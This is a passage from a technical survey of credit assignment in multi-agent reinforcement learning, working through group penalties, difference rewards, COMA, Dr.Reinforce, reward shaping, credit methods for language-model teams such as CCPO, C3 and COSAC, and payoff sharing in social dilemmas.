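$$\frac{\sum_i a(i)}{n-1} < m.$$

For four agents that each choose one level of effort, the left-hand side is 4/3, so one measure, such as the size of a pool, is not enough, but two are.

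Research in economics also supports the effect of group size. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that when an employer observes only joint output, small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones. They report that data from the Current Population Survey, which covers American households, fit this result.

### Penalties for failed joint attempts

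The fines so far punish agents for not contributing. When a penalty instead falls on agents that tried to cooperate and failed, it pushes them away from cooperating, even under a team reward. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, study this in a small game where two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown.

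| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Here $k$ is zero or negative. The agents do best when both choose A or both choose C, but if one chooses A and the other C, both receive the penalty. Choosing B is safe because it never yields less than 0.

Early in training, each agent's partner acts roughly at random, so A and C each yield an average reward of $(10 + k)/3$, and B yields $2/3$. B, the safe action, is therefore better whenever $k$ is below -8. With $k = -100$, A and C average -30.

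Claus and Boutilier compared two types of learner. Independent learners estimated the value of each of their own actions. Joint-action learners estimated the value of every pair of actions and kept a record of how often the partner had chosen each one. Over 100 trials at each setting, joint-action learners reached one of the outcomes worth 10 less often as the penalty grew heavier, and independent learners showed the same general pattern. At $k = -100$, both types were almost certain to settle on B. Joint-action learners had estimates showing that better pairs existed, but they valued their own actions by what the partner usually did, much as agents do under a centralised critic.

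Once both agents choose B, neither has a reason to switch alone, because an agent that tries A or C earns 0 instead of 2. If both leave B at once and pick between A and C at random, they match half the time and average $(10 + k)/2$, which is worse than staying whenever $k$ is below -6.

Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average result across whatever its partners are doing, so it comes to prefer an action that does passably with most partner actions over one that does best with the right partner action. A penalty makes this coordination failure more likely, but it can also happen without one, as it did in Move Box, where the agents settled for the near target.

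The Climb Game, described earlier with Lyu and colleagues' experiments, comes from the same paper, where agents learned by a different method and got a little further. Both agents first chose C, for a reward of 5. Agent 2 then discovered that B gave 6 as long as agent 1 stayed with C, and agent 1 followed by switching to B, which raised the reward to 7. They stopped there because if one agent moved to A alone, both would receive a penalty of 30. Both choosing A would give a reward of 11, but agents that change one at a time can't reach that outcome if they only make changes that raise the reward.

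### Noise or a bad average

A penalty for failing to coordinate doesn't always favour the safe action. *Taming Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Estimator Variance Reduction* (Jafferjee, Ziomek and colleagues, 2022) tested MAPPO on a game in which two agents each choose left or right. They earn 0.5 if both choose right, earn more if both choose left, and lose 1 if they choose differently. The MAPPO agents learned to choose left together in 6 of 10 runs and settled on right in the others.

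Here, left and right each bring the penalty half the time against a random partner, but left has the higher average reward because the agents receive more when they match on it. The average update therefore favours the best outcome from the start, and the failed runs probably came from chance events early in training, as Jafferjee and colleagues argue.

Their remedy, PERLA, reduces that noise by having the critic average over several actions drawn from the partner's current policy, rather than judge an agent's action by the partner's single actual response. This requires agents to share their policies, or actions sampled from them, during training. MAPPO with PERLA found the best outcome in all 10 runs. The same averaging would not help agents overcome a penalty of -100 in Claus and Boutilier's game, because the safe action has the highest average reward there.

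### Predators that must strike together

Suppose two predators in a predator-prey task stand next to a prey that they can catch only by striking at the same moment. A joint strike earns the team 10, but a lone strike brings a miscapture penalty of $p$. In Wolfpack, by contrast, a lone capture earned less than a joint one but carried no penalty.

If the partner strikes with probability $q$ and both predators share the penalty, striking changes an agent's reward by

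$$q(10 + p) - (1-q)\,p.$$

The first term includes $p$ because an agent that joins its partner's strike also prevents the penalty for a lone strike. An untrained predator with six possible actions strikes about one time in six, so striking is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 2.5. With a heavier penalty, the predators learn to leave the prey alone, even though they could catch it together.

In this task, charging the penalty only to the predator that struck alone would encourage cooperation slightly less than charging the whole group. The agent would no longer have any reason to spare its partner a penalty, so its gain from striking would be $10q - (1-q)p$, which is positive only if $p$ is below 2.

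QMIX has a particular difficulty here because it assumes that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. A strike breaks this assumption because it is good if the partner also strikes and bad otherwise. Jafferjee and colleagues note that QMIX and VDN can perform badly in tasks that don't fit their assumptions.

### Learning to overlook failures

If agents abandon good actions because of failures their partners caused, one remedy is to give failures less weight. Claus and Boutilier tried this by changing how joint-action learners explore. In preliminary tests with $k = -10$, learners with ordinary exploration sometimes reached a reward of 10 and sometimes 2. Purely optimistic learners, which judged each action by its best possible reward, did badly because A and C looked equally good and the agents kept mismatching. Learners that also considered how likely the partner was to play the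 matching action reached 10 every time. A third version, which combined the best case with the ordinary average, was just as reliable and incurred fewer penalties during learning.

Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for independent learners, which don't see their partners' actions. Hysteretic and lenient learning are two later attempts to help these learners.

A hysteretic learner, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) explain in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, uses a learning rate $\alpha$ when a result would raise an action's value and a smaller rate $\beta$ when it would lower it. Against a random partner in Claus and Boutilier's game, the value $Q$ of action A settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

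$$\alpha\,(10 - Q) = \beta\,\big[(Q - 0) + (Q - k)\big].$$

Writing $\rho$ for $\beta/\alpha$, this gives A a value of $(10 + \rho k)/(1 + 2\rho)$. The same calculation gives B a value of $2/(1 + 2\rho)$. A therefore comes out ahead whenever

$$k > -\frac{8}{\rho}.$$

An ordinary learner has $\rho = 1$, which gives the threshold of -8 found earlier. If downward steps are a tenth of the size of upward ones, the agent tolerates penalties as heavy as -80. At $k = -10$, it values A at 7.5 and B at about 1.7, while an ordinary learner values them at 0 and 0.67.

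Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. The agent ignores most low rewards early in training and fewer as training goes on. One way to do this is to try an action several times and learn only from the best result. If the partner acts at random and $k = -100$, the best of five tries averages about 8.3 for A and 1.7 for B. By the time the agent learns from every result, its partner should no longer be acting at random.

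Both methods assume that bad results come from a partner's exploration. When they come from the environment instead, an optimistic learner can overvalue an action. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 or -10 with equal chance, whatever the other agents do. Its true average is 0, but a hysteretic learner with $\rho = 0.1$ values it at about 8.2 and would choose it over a certain reward of 5. Optimism also does not help two agents decide whether to meet at A or at C.

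Maisonhaute and colleagues report that the original version, hysteretic Q-learning, did better than distributed Q-learning in a hunt where four predators had to coordinate with only a partial view of their surroundings. Distributed Q-learning is the more optimistic of the two, because it ignores every result that would lower a value. The comparison therefore supports mild optimism over extreme optimism, but doesn't show how much either improves on ordinary learning. Other researchers have combined hysteretic updates with deep Q-networks to control traffic lights, again because exploration at neighbouring junctions can make a good decision at one junction look bad.

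### Who pays for a collision

Papers often don't make clear whether a penalty is individual or collective. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of cooperative navigation, where Lowe and colleagues' paper leaves unclear whether every agent is penalised for a collision or only those involved. The released code first penalises the colliding agents and then spreads the penalty over the whole team, so all agents receive the same reward.

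Whether collision penalties fall on the whole group or only on the agents that collide determines whether defection is possible in the task. Suppose that moving to an uncovered landmark would raise the reward of each of three agents by 0.4, but carries a 50% chance of a collision that gives the two agents involved a penalty of 1 each. The group would gain 1.2 and lose 1 on average, so the move benefits it. If only the colliding agents are penalised, the agent that moves gains 0.4 but loses 0.5 on average. It does better by staying away, which is a defection. If the whole team shares the total of rewards and penalties, the agent gains by moving, so an agent that stays away has failed to learn.

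Maisonhaute and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. One study they examined describes its reward as cooperative without specifying whether the agents share it fully. In the popular software tools they reviewed, the environment computes the rewards, so researchers usually have to modify it to switch from individual to shared rewards. One library, MARLlib, keeps separate cooperative versions of its environments for this purpose. Two studies can therefore train their agents on different rewards under the same task name.

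Agents also need information about why they were penalised. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) studies radios that repeatedly choose among channels of unknown quality. If two radios pick the same channel, neither transmits anything, and neither can identify the other. Although the penalty is equal, a selfish radio can benefit from causing collisions if the others are designed to leave a channel that seems blocked. It can occupy the best channel until they leave and then keep it.

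To make this unprofitable, the others must keep using the contested channel and accept the collisions, which they can do only if they can recognise a collision. Boursier and Perchet prove that when each radio observes only its own reward, no set of strategies can always come close to the best collective result and also deny a selfish radio a lasting advantage. A radio that receives no reward cannot tell whether it collided with a rival or the channel was bad. When the radios can observe collisions, they can remove the selfish radio's advantage by threatening lasting punishment, and their collective result is nearly as good as a central controller's.

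### Where group penalties help

Group penalties are better at preserving cooperation than at creating it. In the ten-agent game, agents that contribute half the time respond only to a fine above 256, but a fine of 0.8 is enough to keep agents contributing if they already do so 95% of the time. Designers could therefore establish cooperation by other means and then add the group fine.

Even this approach fails in very large groups. If each agent keeps its unit by accident one time in twenty, a group of four pays the fine in 19% of rounds and a group of ten in 40%. A group of 101 pays in more than 99%, even if every member tries to contribute, and the fine has to exceed 84 to keep them contributing. Where designers can see who kept a unit, they can avoid the problem by fining that agent alone. Agents can sometimes punish one another instead. For example, the punishment stage in Avalon-M1's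 public goods game kept contributions close to the maximum.

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence on how the size of a team-wide penalty affects behaviour. It describes agents trained to play a commercial video game in which two teams of three skate against each other. A team scores by carrying the ball past a series of checkpoints and then throwing it into a goal. Extra laps before the throw earn more points, but the team risks losing the ball and all its progress. Every member of a team received the same reward, and whenever one team earned a reward, every member of the other team received a penalty.

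| Penalty, compared with the opponents' reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| None | Learned quickly to score several points at once, but slowly to defend |
| Half | Often tried for several points and defended well |
| Equal | Cautious and defensive, never tried for several points |

The full penalty made agents avoid the riskier play, as the analysis of failed attempts would suggest. But it also made the game zero-sum, so preventing an opponent's point was worth as much as scoring one. Caution may simply have been the better strategy under those rewards. The agents still learned to pass, guard the goal and divide roles, so the shared penalty did not stop them from cooperating.

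Penalties caused a more obvious failure in an earlier version, where agents could select actions that the game did not currently allow. Training was unstable, and with penalties the agents eventually did nothing. Iskander and colleagues solved this by blocking the unavailable actions. They also trained agents on larger batches of experience, because an agent that shares rewards and penalties it did not cause can associate them with whatever it was doing at the time.

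## Rewards that isolate each agent's contribution

A team reward is noisy because it includes the effects of the other agents' actions. If designers can estimate what the team would have achieved without one agent's action, they can subtract that amount and reward the agent only for what its action added.

### The difference reward

Let $R(a_i, a_{-i})$ be the team's result when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take the actions $a_{-i}$. The difference reward is

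$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $c_i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. The second term does not depend on $a_i$. Switching from one action to another therefore changes $D_i$ by exactly as much as it changes the team's result, and the two rank the agent's actions in the same order. An agent cannot raise its difference reward by lowering the group's total, so it has no motive to defect.

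In the contribution game, the team's result is the number of contributors, and the natural default is to keep the unit. If $m$ of the other agents contribute, an agent's difference reward is $(m+1) - m = 1$ if it contributes and $m - m = 0$ if it keeps its unit, so the others' choices cancel out. With 101 agents, an agent learning from the team reward needed about 400 rounds to detect the benefit of contributing, whereas an agent learning from the difference reward only has to try each action once.

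| Reward, 101 agents | Effect of contributing | Noise from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | -0.98 | 0.1 |
| Team | 1 | 5 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 |

Removing the noise produces cooperation only if the subtraction starts from the team's result. If designers of the four-agent game apply the same subtraction to an agent's own payoff, contributing scores -0.5 and keeping scores 0, again without noise, so the agent learns to defect.

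Difference rewards do not cure coordination failure either. In the version of the game where the pool pays out only if all four agents contribute, the last contributor raises the total from -3 to 4, for a difference reward of 7. Any other contributor loses its unit and scores -1. If each of the other agents contributes with probability $q$, contributing pays on average when

$$7q^3 > 1 - q^3,$$

which means $q$ above 0.5. The threshold is the same under the team reward, because both rewards give an agent the same average incentive. It is lower than the 0.79 required under individual rewards, but agents that start out contributing less than half the time will still learn to keep their units.

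### The bar problem

The idea comes from research on large systems with little central control, such as communication networks and groups of satellites. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) proposed running a separate reinforcement learner in each part of such a system. A "world utility" measures how well the whole system performs, and each learner pursues a "private utility". Wolpert and Tumer asked which private utilities would lead to a high world utility. They pointed out that the designer of such a system can choose an agent's entire reward, whereas economic regulators have to work around the preferences people already hold.

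Among their test cases were variants of the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide independently whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. A simplified version shows why the choice of reward matters. Twenty agents each decide whether to go. If $x$ of them go, each visitor's enjoyment is $10 - x$, and those who stay at home get 0. The group's total is $x(10-x)$, and a visitor's difference reward is

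$$x(10-x) - (x-1)(11-x) = 11 - 2x.$$

| Visitors | Enjoyment of each visitor | Group total | Difference reward of each visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | -1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | -7 |

With individual rewards, agents gain by joining until nine are there, when the group's total reward is 9. Each newcomer makes the bar less pleasant for everyone already inside, and the difference reward includes this effect while the individual reward ignores it. A sixth visitor would receive 4 but reduce the reward of each of the other five by 1, so its difference reward is -1 and it does better to stay at home. Attendance settles at five, where the total is highest.

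A team reward also favours five visitors, but it is noisier. The difference reward removes all of this noise in the contribution game. Here it removes much of it, but some remains because the effect of one more visitor depends on how many others turn up.

In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe two criteria from Wolpert and Tumer's later work. A reward is "factored" if it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team's result does, and it has low "opacity" if it varies little with what the other agents do. In the bar problem, individual rewards are not factored. Team rewards are always factored, but their opacity rises with the size of the group.

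### COMA's learned comparison

To use a difference reward, designers must choose a default action and find out what the team would have received if the agent had taken it. A simulator can calculate this with an extra run for each agent. But designers cannot always reset the environment and replay a step with one action changed, and many tasks have no obvious default action.

COMA uses its centralised critic to avoid both problems. The critic estimates $Q$, the return the team can expect from a given combination of actions. Training then credits agent $i$ in four steps.

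1. All the agents act. The critic takes in the state of the environment and the actions of every agent except agent $i$.
2. The critic produces an estimate of the team's return for each action that agent $i$ could have taken.
3. The training procedure averages these estimates, weighting each action by the probability that agent $i$'s policy gives it.
4. It subtracts this average from the estimate for the action agent $i$ took. If the result is positive, the action becomes more likely; if negative, less likely.

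As a formula, the advantage of agent $i$'s action is

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\,Q(s, b, a_{-i}),$$

where $s$ is the state, $h_i$ the agent's own history and $b$ runs over its possible actions. The agent's average behaviour takes the place of the default action.

When agent 1 contributes half the time and is the only contributor in a round of the four-agent game, an ordinary critic makes agent 1 less likely to contribute again. COMA's critic values contributing at 1 and keeping at 0. Agent 1 does each half the time, so its average is 0.5, and contributing has an advantage of 0.5 over that average. If the other three agents had also contributed, the values would have been 4 and 3, and the advantage would still have been 0.5.

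The advantage of contributing shrinks as the agent contributes more often. When it contributes 90% of the time, contributing has an advantage of only 0.1, while keeping has an advantage of -0.9. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* gives this as a reason training becomes more stable as policies settle.

Subtracting the average does not change the direction of learning. Call the average $B$. It does not depend on which action agent $i$ took, so its expected effect on the update is

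$$\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a)\,B = B\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_i(a) = B\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

An agent's action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. On average, COMA therefore pushes the agents in the same direction as any accurate critic of the team's return. The paper proves that this leads to a local optimum, but in the Climb Game that optimum may still be the safe outcome.

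COMA's critic also saves computation by taking the other agents' actions as input. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs, whereas a network with one output for every combination of actions would need 100,000.

The paper tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each unit could see only as far as it could shoot. All units received the same reward, based on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and for winning. The table shows average win rates over 35 training runs. The "ordinary baseline" method also learned centralised values but subtracted the expected return of the state instead of COMA's average.

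| Team | Better of two independent methods | Centralised critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

The comparison with the ordinary baseline is the best test of COMA's subtraction. COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap for three of the four teams. Its larger lead over the independent methods is harder to interpret, because their critics also shared layers with the actors, and Lyu and colleagues found little difference between centralised and decentralised critics on StarCraft. With the mixed team, COMA won less often than a simple rule in which the units advance and attack one enemy at a time.

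### Differencing the reward itself

COMA's comparison is only as accurate as its critic, which is hard to train accurately. The critic learns partly from its own estimates of later returns, and these change whenever the agents' policies do. It must also be accurate about actions the agents rarely take, because the average includes them.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid learning these values. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, applies the subtraction to the reward at each step:

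$$\Delta R_i = R(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s)\,R(s, b, a_{-i}).$$

The agent learns from the discounted sum of these differences from the current step onwards. Computing them requires a known reward function or a simulator that designers can reset. When neither is available, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict the team's reward from the state and the joint action. The network has as many combinations to learn as COMA's critic, but it trains on rewards the agents have received, so its targets do not change as the policies change.

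Castellini and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks on 10-by-10 grids, with ten runs for each setting. In one task, rovers had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies with three rovers but not with larger teams, though Dr.ReinforceR always did better than COMA. Dr.Reinforce, which used the true reward function, kept learning good policies as the team grew. This suggests that Dr.ReinforceR fell short because its learned rewards were not accurate enough.

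In the other task, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR did nearly as well as the version with the true rewards. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than even independent learners. Castellini and colleagues had tuned every method's learning rates on teams of three and reused them for larger teams, so COMA might have done better if its rates had been tuned for those larger teams.

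Dr.Reinforce can miss an action's delayed effects. Suppose one agent can press a switch that gives the team a reward of 10 at the next step, whatever anyone does then. Pressing it doesn't change the present reward, so the first difference is 0. The next difference is also 0, because the team receives the 10 whichever action the agent takes at that step, so the agent gets no credit for pressing the switch. With an accurate COMA critic, it would get credit, because the value of pressing includes later rewards.

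Castellini and colleagues argue that their subtraction, like COMA's, leaves the average update unchanged. Their proof treats the subtracted amount as independent of the agent's current action. That holds for the current step, but the amounts subtracted at later steps depend on states that the action helped bring about. The method is therefore safest where good actions are rewarded immediately, as when a rover moves closer to a landmark. It would be a poor choice for hidden gifts, where dropping the key is rewarded only once the partner has used it.

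### What reward shaping cannot change

Designers often speed up learning by adding small bonuses for progress. Potential-based shaping is a way of doing this without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a whole episode, each bonus cancels against the next deduction. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, only the potentials of the first and last states remain:

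$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final potential is zero, every joint policy's return shifts by the same amount, so an agent gains exactly as much from changing its policy as it did without shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that this kind of shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged even when the agents have different rewards. It also shows that any other form of shaping changes them in some games.

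The repeated contribution game shows the cancellation. Let the potential be 10 for every agent that contributed in the previous round, with a discount factor of 0.95. An agent that contributes raises the next state's potential by 10 and receives a bonus of 9.5. In the following round, it pays 10 for starting from that state, which is worth 9.5 when discounted. The bonus and the deduction cancel, and contributing still costs the agent 0.5. (If designers forget to set the final potential to zero, the agent never repays the last bonus, and the shaping becomes a subsidy.)

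Potential-based shaping therefore cannot remove the motive to defect from a social dilemma. If defection by everyone is the only equilibrium, it remains the only one after shaping. To change this, designers need to add something else to each player's reward, such as the other player's reward. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, this makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

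Shaping may still help when a game has several equilibria, as in the stag hunt or an indefinitely repeated contribution game. Early in training, an agent receives the bonus of 9.5 before its critic has learned about the later deduction, so it may try contributing more often. If enough agents do this at once, they could reach a point from which cooperation sustains itself. The theorems concern which equilibria exist, not which one the agents find, so they can't be used to predict how often this would happen.

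Shaping can also be added to a team reward. There is no dilemma to remove in that case, so the only aim is to make each agent's credit clearer. Ayvaz and colleagues did this for simulated road users that they trained to make a self-driving car crash. Their potential is based on the future reward the other vehicles would collect if one vehicle disappeared. That vehicle earns more when its latest action has raised this future reward, which a second network estimates. Ayvaz and colleagues report that the method was considerably better at producing crashes than either individual or team rewards.

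### Removing or replacing a language model's message

Teams of language models often receive a single score for their final answer. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. In each pair, a Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. If both receive the score for the answer, the Thinker can earn credit for useless reasoning. In some pairs, the Solver did better without the Thinker.

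Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's reasoning. The Thinker's credit is the difference between the two scores,

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker earns 1 when its reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0 when it makes no difference and -1 when it misleads the Solver. The team cannot answer without the Solver, so the Solver learns from a combination of the joint and solo scores.

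The results were mixed. With one training algorithm, all four models tested scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher under CCPO than under a shared score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems similar to those used in training. Across all the benchmarks reported for that algorithm, CCPO did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. The largest changes came on AMC23, where CCPO gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. With a second training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 under CCPO and 87.0% under the shared score. Some of CCPO's gains may have come from the additional computation it used to obtain the solo answers.

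Li and colleagues tried an alternative that needs less computation, in which the models rate themselves and each other. These ratings slightly adjust each model's reward, which still depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. On MATH500, the results were again close to those with the shared score.

Deleting an agent's message measures the value of having the agent there at all and puts the rest of the team in an unusual situation. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State* that deletion shifts the credit for every message the agent might have written at that point by the same amount. The ranking of those messages stays correct, but credit is no longer comparable between agents.

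Their own method, C3, replaces the message instead. C3 returns to the point where the agent wrote the message, samples several alternatives from the same model, lets the team finish the task from each one and compares the average scores. This works because everything the later models read is recorded, unlike the state of most physical environments. If something unrecorded affects what follows, the guarantee no longer holds.

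In tests on two-model teams, C3 ran the task to completion four times from each alternative. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with reference rankings based on 16 completions, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two such reference rankings. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29. A two-model team that Chen and colleagues trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with a method that gives all agents the same credit.

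### Estimating credit without extra runs

Every completion in C3 requires another evaluation of the team's answer, which can be expensive. COSAC, the method that Deshmukh and colleagues developed, estimates credit from the attempts the team has already made. It is designed for teams whose members act in a fixed order and can see what came before. The credit of agent $k$ is

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}],$$

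the change in the team's expected reward once agent $k$ has acted. COSAC estimates it in three steps.

1. The team makes a batch of attempts. A regression then fits a score to each agent's possible actions, so that the scores of the actions taken add up as closely as possible to the team's reward.
2. For each agent, the later agents' policies generate hypothetical continuations, both from the action it took and from alternatives.
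3. The fitted scores, rather than the real task, determine the value of these continuations. The agent receives credit for its own score and for any change in what the later agents do.

In the contribution game, the regression would be exact, because every contribution adds 1. It fits badly when the value of one agent's action depends on another's. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents earn 1 if their numbers are both odd or both even, and lose 1 otherwise. With separate scores for each agent, COSAC's average regret (the reward lost during learning, on a normalised scale) was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for a method that gave both agents the same credit. When the regression also included scores for pairs of actions, COSAC's regret fell to 0.084. The number of these combinations grows quickly with team size.

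In a broader set of simulated tasks, crediting each agent separately helped only as teams grew, as one would expect from the noise calculation for team rewards. All the methods could use the same number of reward evaluations.

| Average regret | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every agent | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

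C3 did badly here because its extra completions used up evaluations that the other methods could use for learning. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, who showed that C3 assigns credit accurately. When evaluations are limited, more accurate credit may not improve learning enough to make up for the evaluations it uses.

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of small language models. Four models answered ten science questions in turn, each reading the earlier answers. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC reduced regret by 17% compared with shared credit. When it depended on each model being correct, the gap was smaller, and shared credit finished slightly ahead.

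In a coding team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, COSAC reduced regret by 61%, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.051$). Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 runs, so most of the benefit came from faster learning. Both experiments measured performance only on the training tasks, so they do not show whether the teams became better at new ones.

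### Building credit from local rewards

Some environments record a separate reward for each agent. Adding these rewards up and then trying to recover each agent's contribution wastes information. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) keep the rewards separate and work out which ones each agent could have affected.

Their method draws a graph with a link from one agent to another whenever the first can influence what happens to the second at the next step. Influence can also pass through intermediaries. If agent 1 affects agent 2, which then affects agent 3, agent 1's action can reach agent 3 after two steps. Let $T_{ji}$ be the number of steps before agent $j$'s action can reach agent $i$. The update for agent $j$ is then proportional to

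$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \pi_j(a_j \mid s_j) \sum_{k \ge T_{ji}} \gamma^k r_{i,k}\Big],$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s reward $k$ steps later. Rewards that arrive before agent $j$ could have influenced them add only noise, so the method leaves them out. Unlike Freed and colleagues' method, it does this even for teammates that the agent affects later.

The reduction in samples depends on how closely the agents interact. Le and Ta prove an upper limit on the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. For ten agents that hardly affect one another, this limit is roughly a tenth of the limit for ordinary training on the summed reward. If every agent immediately affects every other, as in the contribution game, the limit is no lower than for ordinary training.

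Designers rarely know the graph in advance, so Le and Ta also learn it from experience. One network predicts an agent's action from that agent's own state, and another also uses the change in a second agent's state. If this extra information makes the prediction clearly more accurate, the action probably affected the second agent, and the method adds a link.

They tested the learned graph on level-based foraging, in which agents often have to work together to collect food. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

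| Algorithm | Individual rewards | Summed reward | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned graph did almost as well as one that Le and Ta designed from their knowledge of the task, which linked nearby agents. It did not improve results on SMAClite, a simplified version of the StarCraft tasks. Le and Ta note that the method assumes an agent can tell from its own state which other agents might affect it, and that it may fail when agents influence one another more through their positions than through their actions.

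A missing link does more damage than extra noise. If one agent harms another and the graph has no link from the first to the second, the first agent's update leaves out that harm. With no links, each agent learns only from its individual reward, and the full motive to defect returns.

### What designers must be able to do

All these methods need a designer who can set the team's objective and decide what each agent learns from. They also need an estimate of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which can come from a simulator, a critic, a fitted reward or a replay of the task. A company training its own team of robots or language models can often meet these conditions.

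These rewards are harder to use when the agents belong to different owners. A firm that trains a pricing or trading agent on its own profits has no reason to reward it instead for what it adds to everyone's profits. The firm's rivals may also refuse to share the data needed to calculate that contribution.

Difference rewards also do not have to add up to what the team produced. In the contribution game that pays out only if all four agents contribute, each agent's difference reward is 7, for a total of 28, but the group gains only 4. This does not matter in training, but if the agents' owners expected to be paid these rewards in money, an outsider would have to provide the other 24.

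## Rewards that share the agents' payoffs

Agents with different owners might still cooperate if each had a stake in the others' results. Under reward sharing, each agent gives a fixed share of its reward to the others and receives part of theirs. This only redistributes the group's own rewards, whereas difference rewards and the local cooperation reward that Yang and colleagues added to their grid game have to be supplied from outside the group.

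### How much sharing removes the dilemma

Suppose each of $n$ agents gives away a share $s$ of its reward, which the others split equally. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$r_i' = (1-s)\,r_i + \frac{s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

In the four-agent contribution game, contributing costs an agent 0.5 and brings each of the other three 0.5. The contributor now bears only $1-s$ of its loss and receives $s/3$ of each of the three gains, so the slope of its reward becomes

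$$-0.5\,(1-s) + \frac{s}{3}\times 1.5 = -0.5 + s.$$

Agents therefore learn to contribute once $s$ exceeds one half.

| Share given away | Weight on own reward | Weight on each other agent's reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, each agent's own reward counts as much as anyone else's, so all four learn from the group's average reward. This is full sharing, which differs from a team reward only in scale. With $n$ agents, each gives away $(n-1)/n$ of its own reward.

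If the rules multiply contributions by $m$, the slope is $m/n - 1 + s$ and the threshold is $1 - m/n$. Ten agents with a multiplier of 5 still need to give away half of their payoffs. With 101 agents and a multiplier of 2, they must give away more than 98%, which is close to the 99% of full sharing.

Sharing payoffs reduces both motives for defecting, whereas lowering $T$ from 4 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma removed greed but left fear in place. Sharing lowers the defector's payoff to $4(1-s)$ and raises the exploited cooperator's to $4s$. When $s$ is above one quarter, defecting against a cooperator yields less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector yields more than the 1 from mutual defection, so cooperation is better whatever the partner does.

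It is less effective against coordination failure. When the pool pays out only if all four agents contribute, and each of the others contributes with probability $q$, contributing is worthwhile if

$$q^3 > \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

Even full sharing lowers the required $q$ only to 0.5, the same threshold as under a team reward.

### Measuring the threshold in longer tasks

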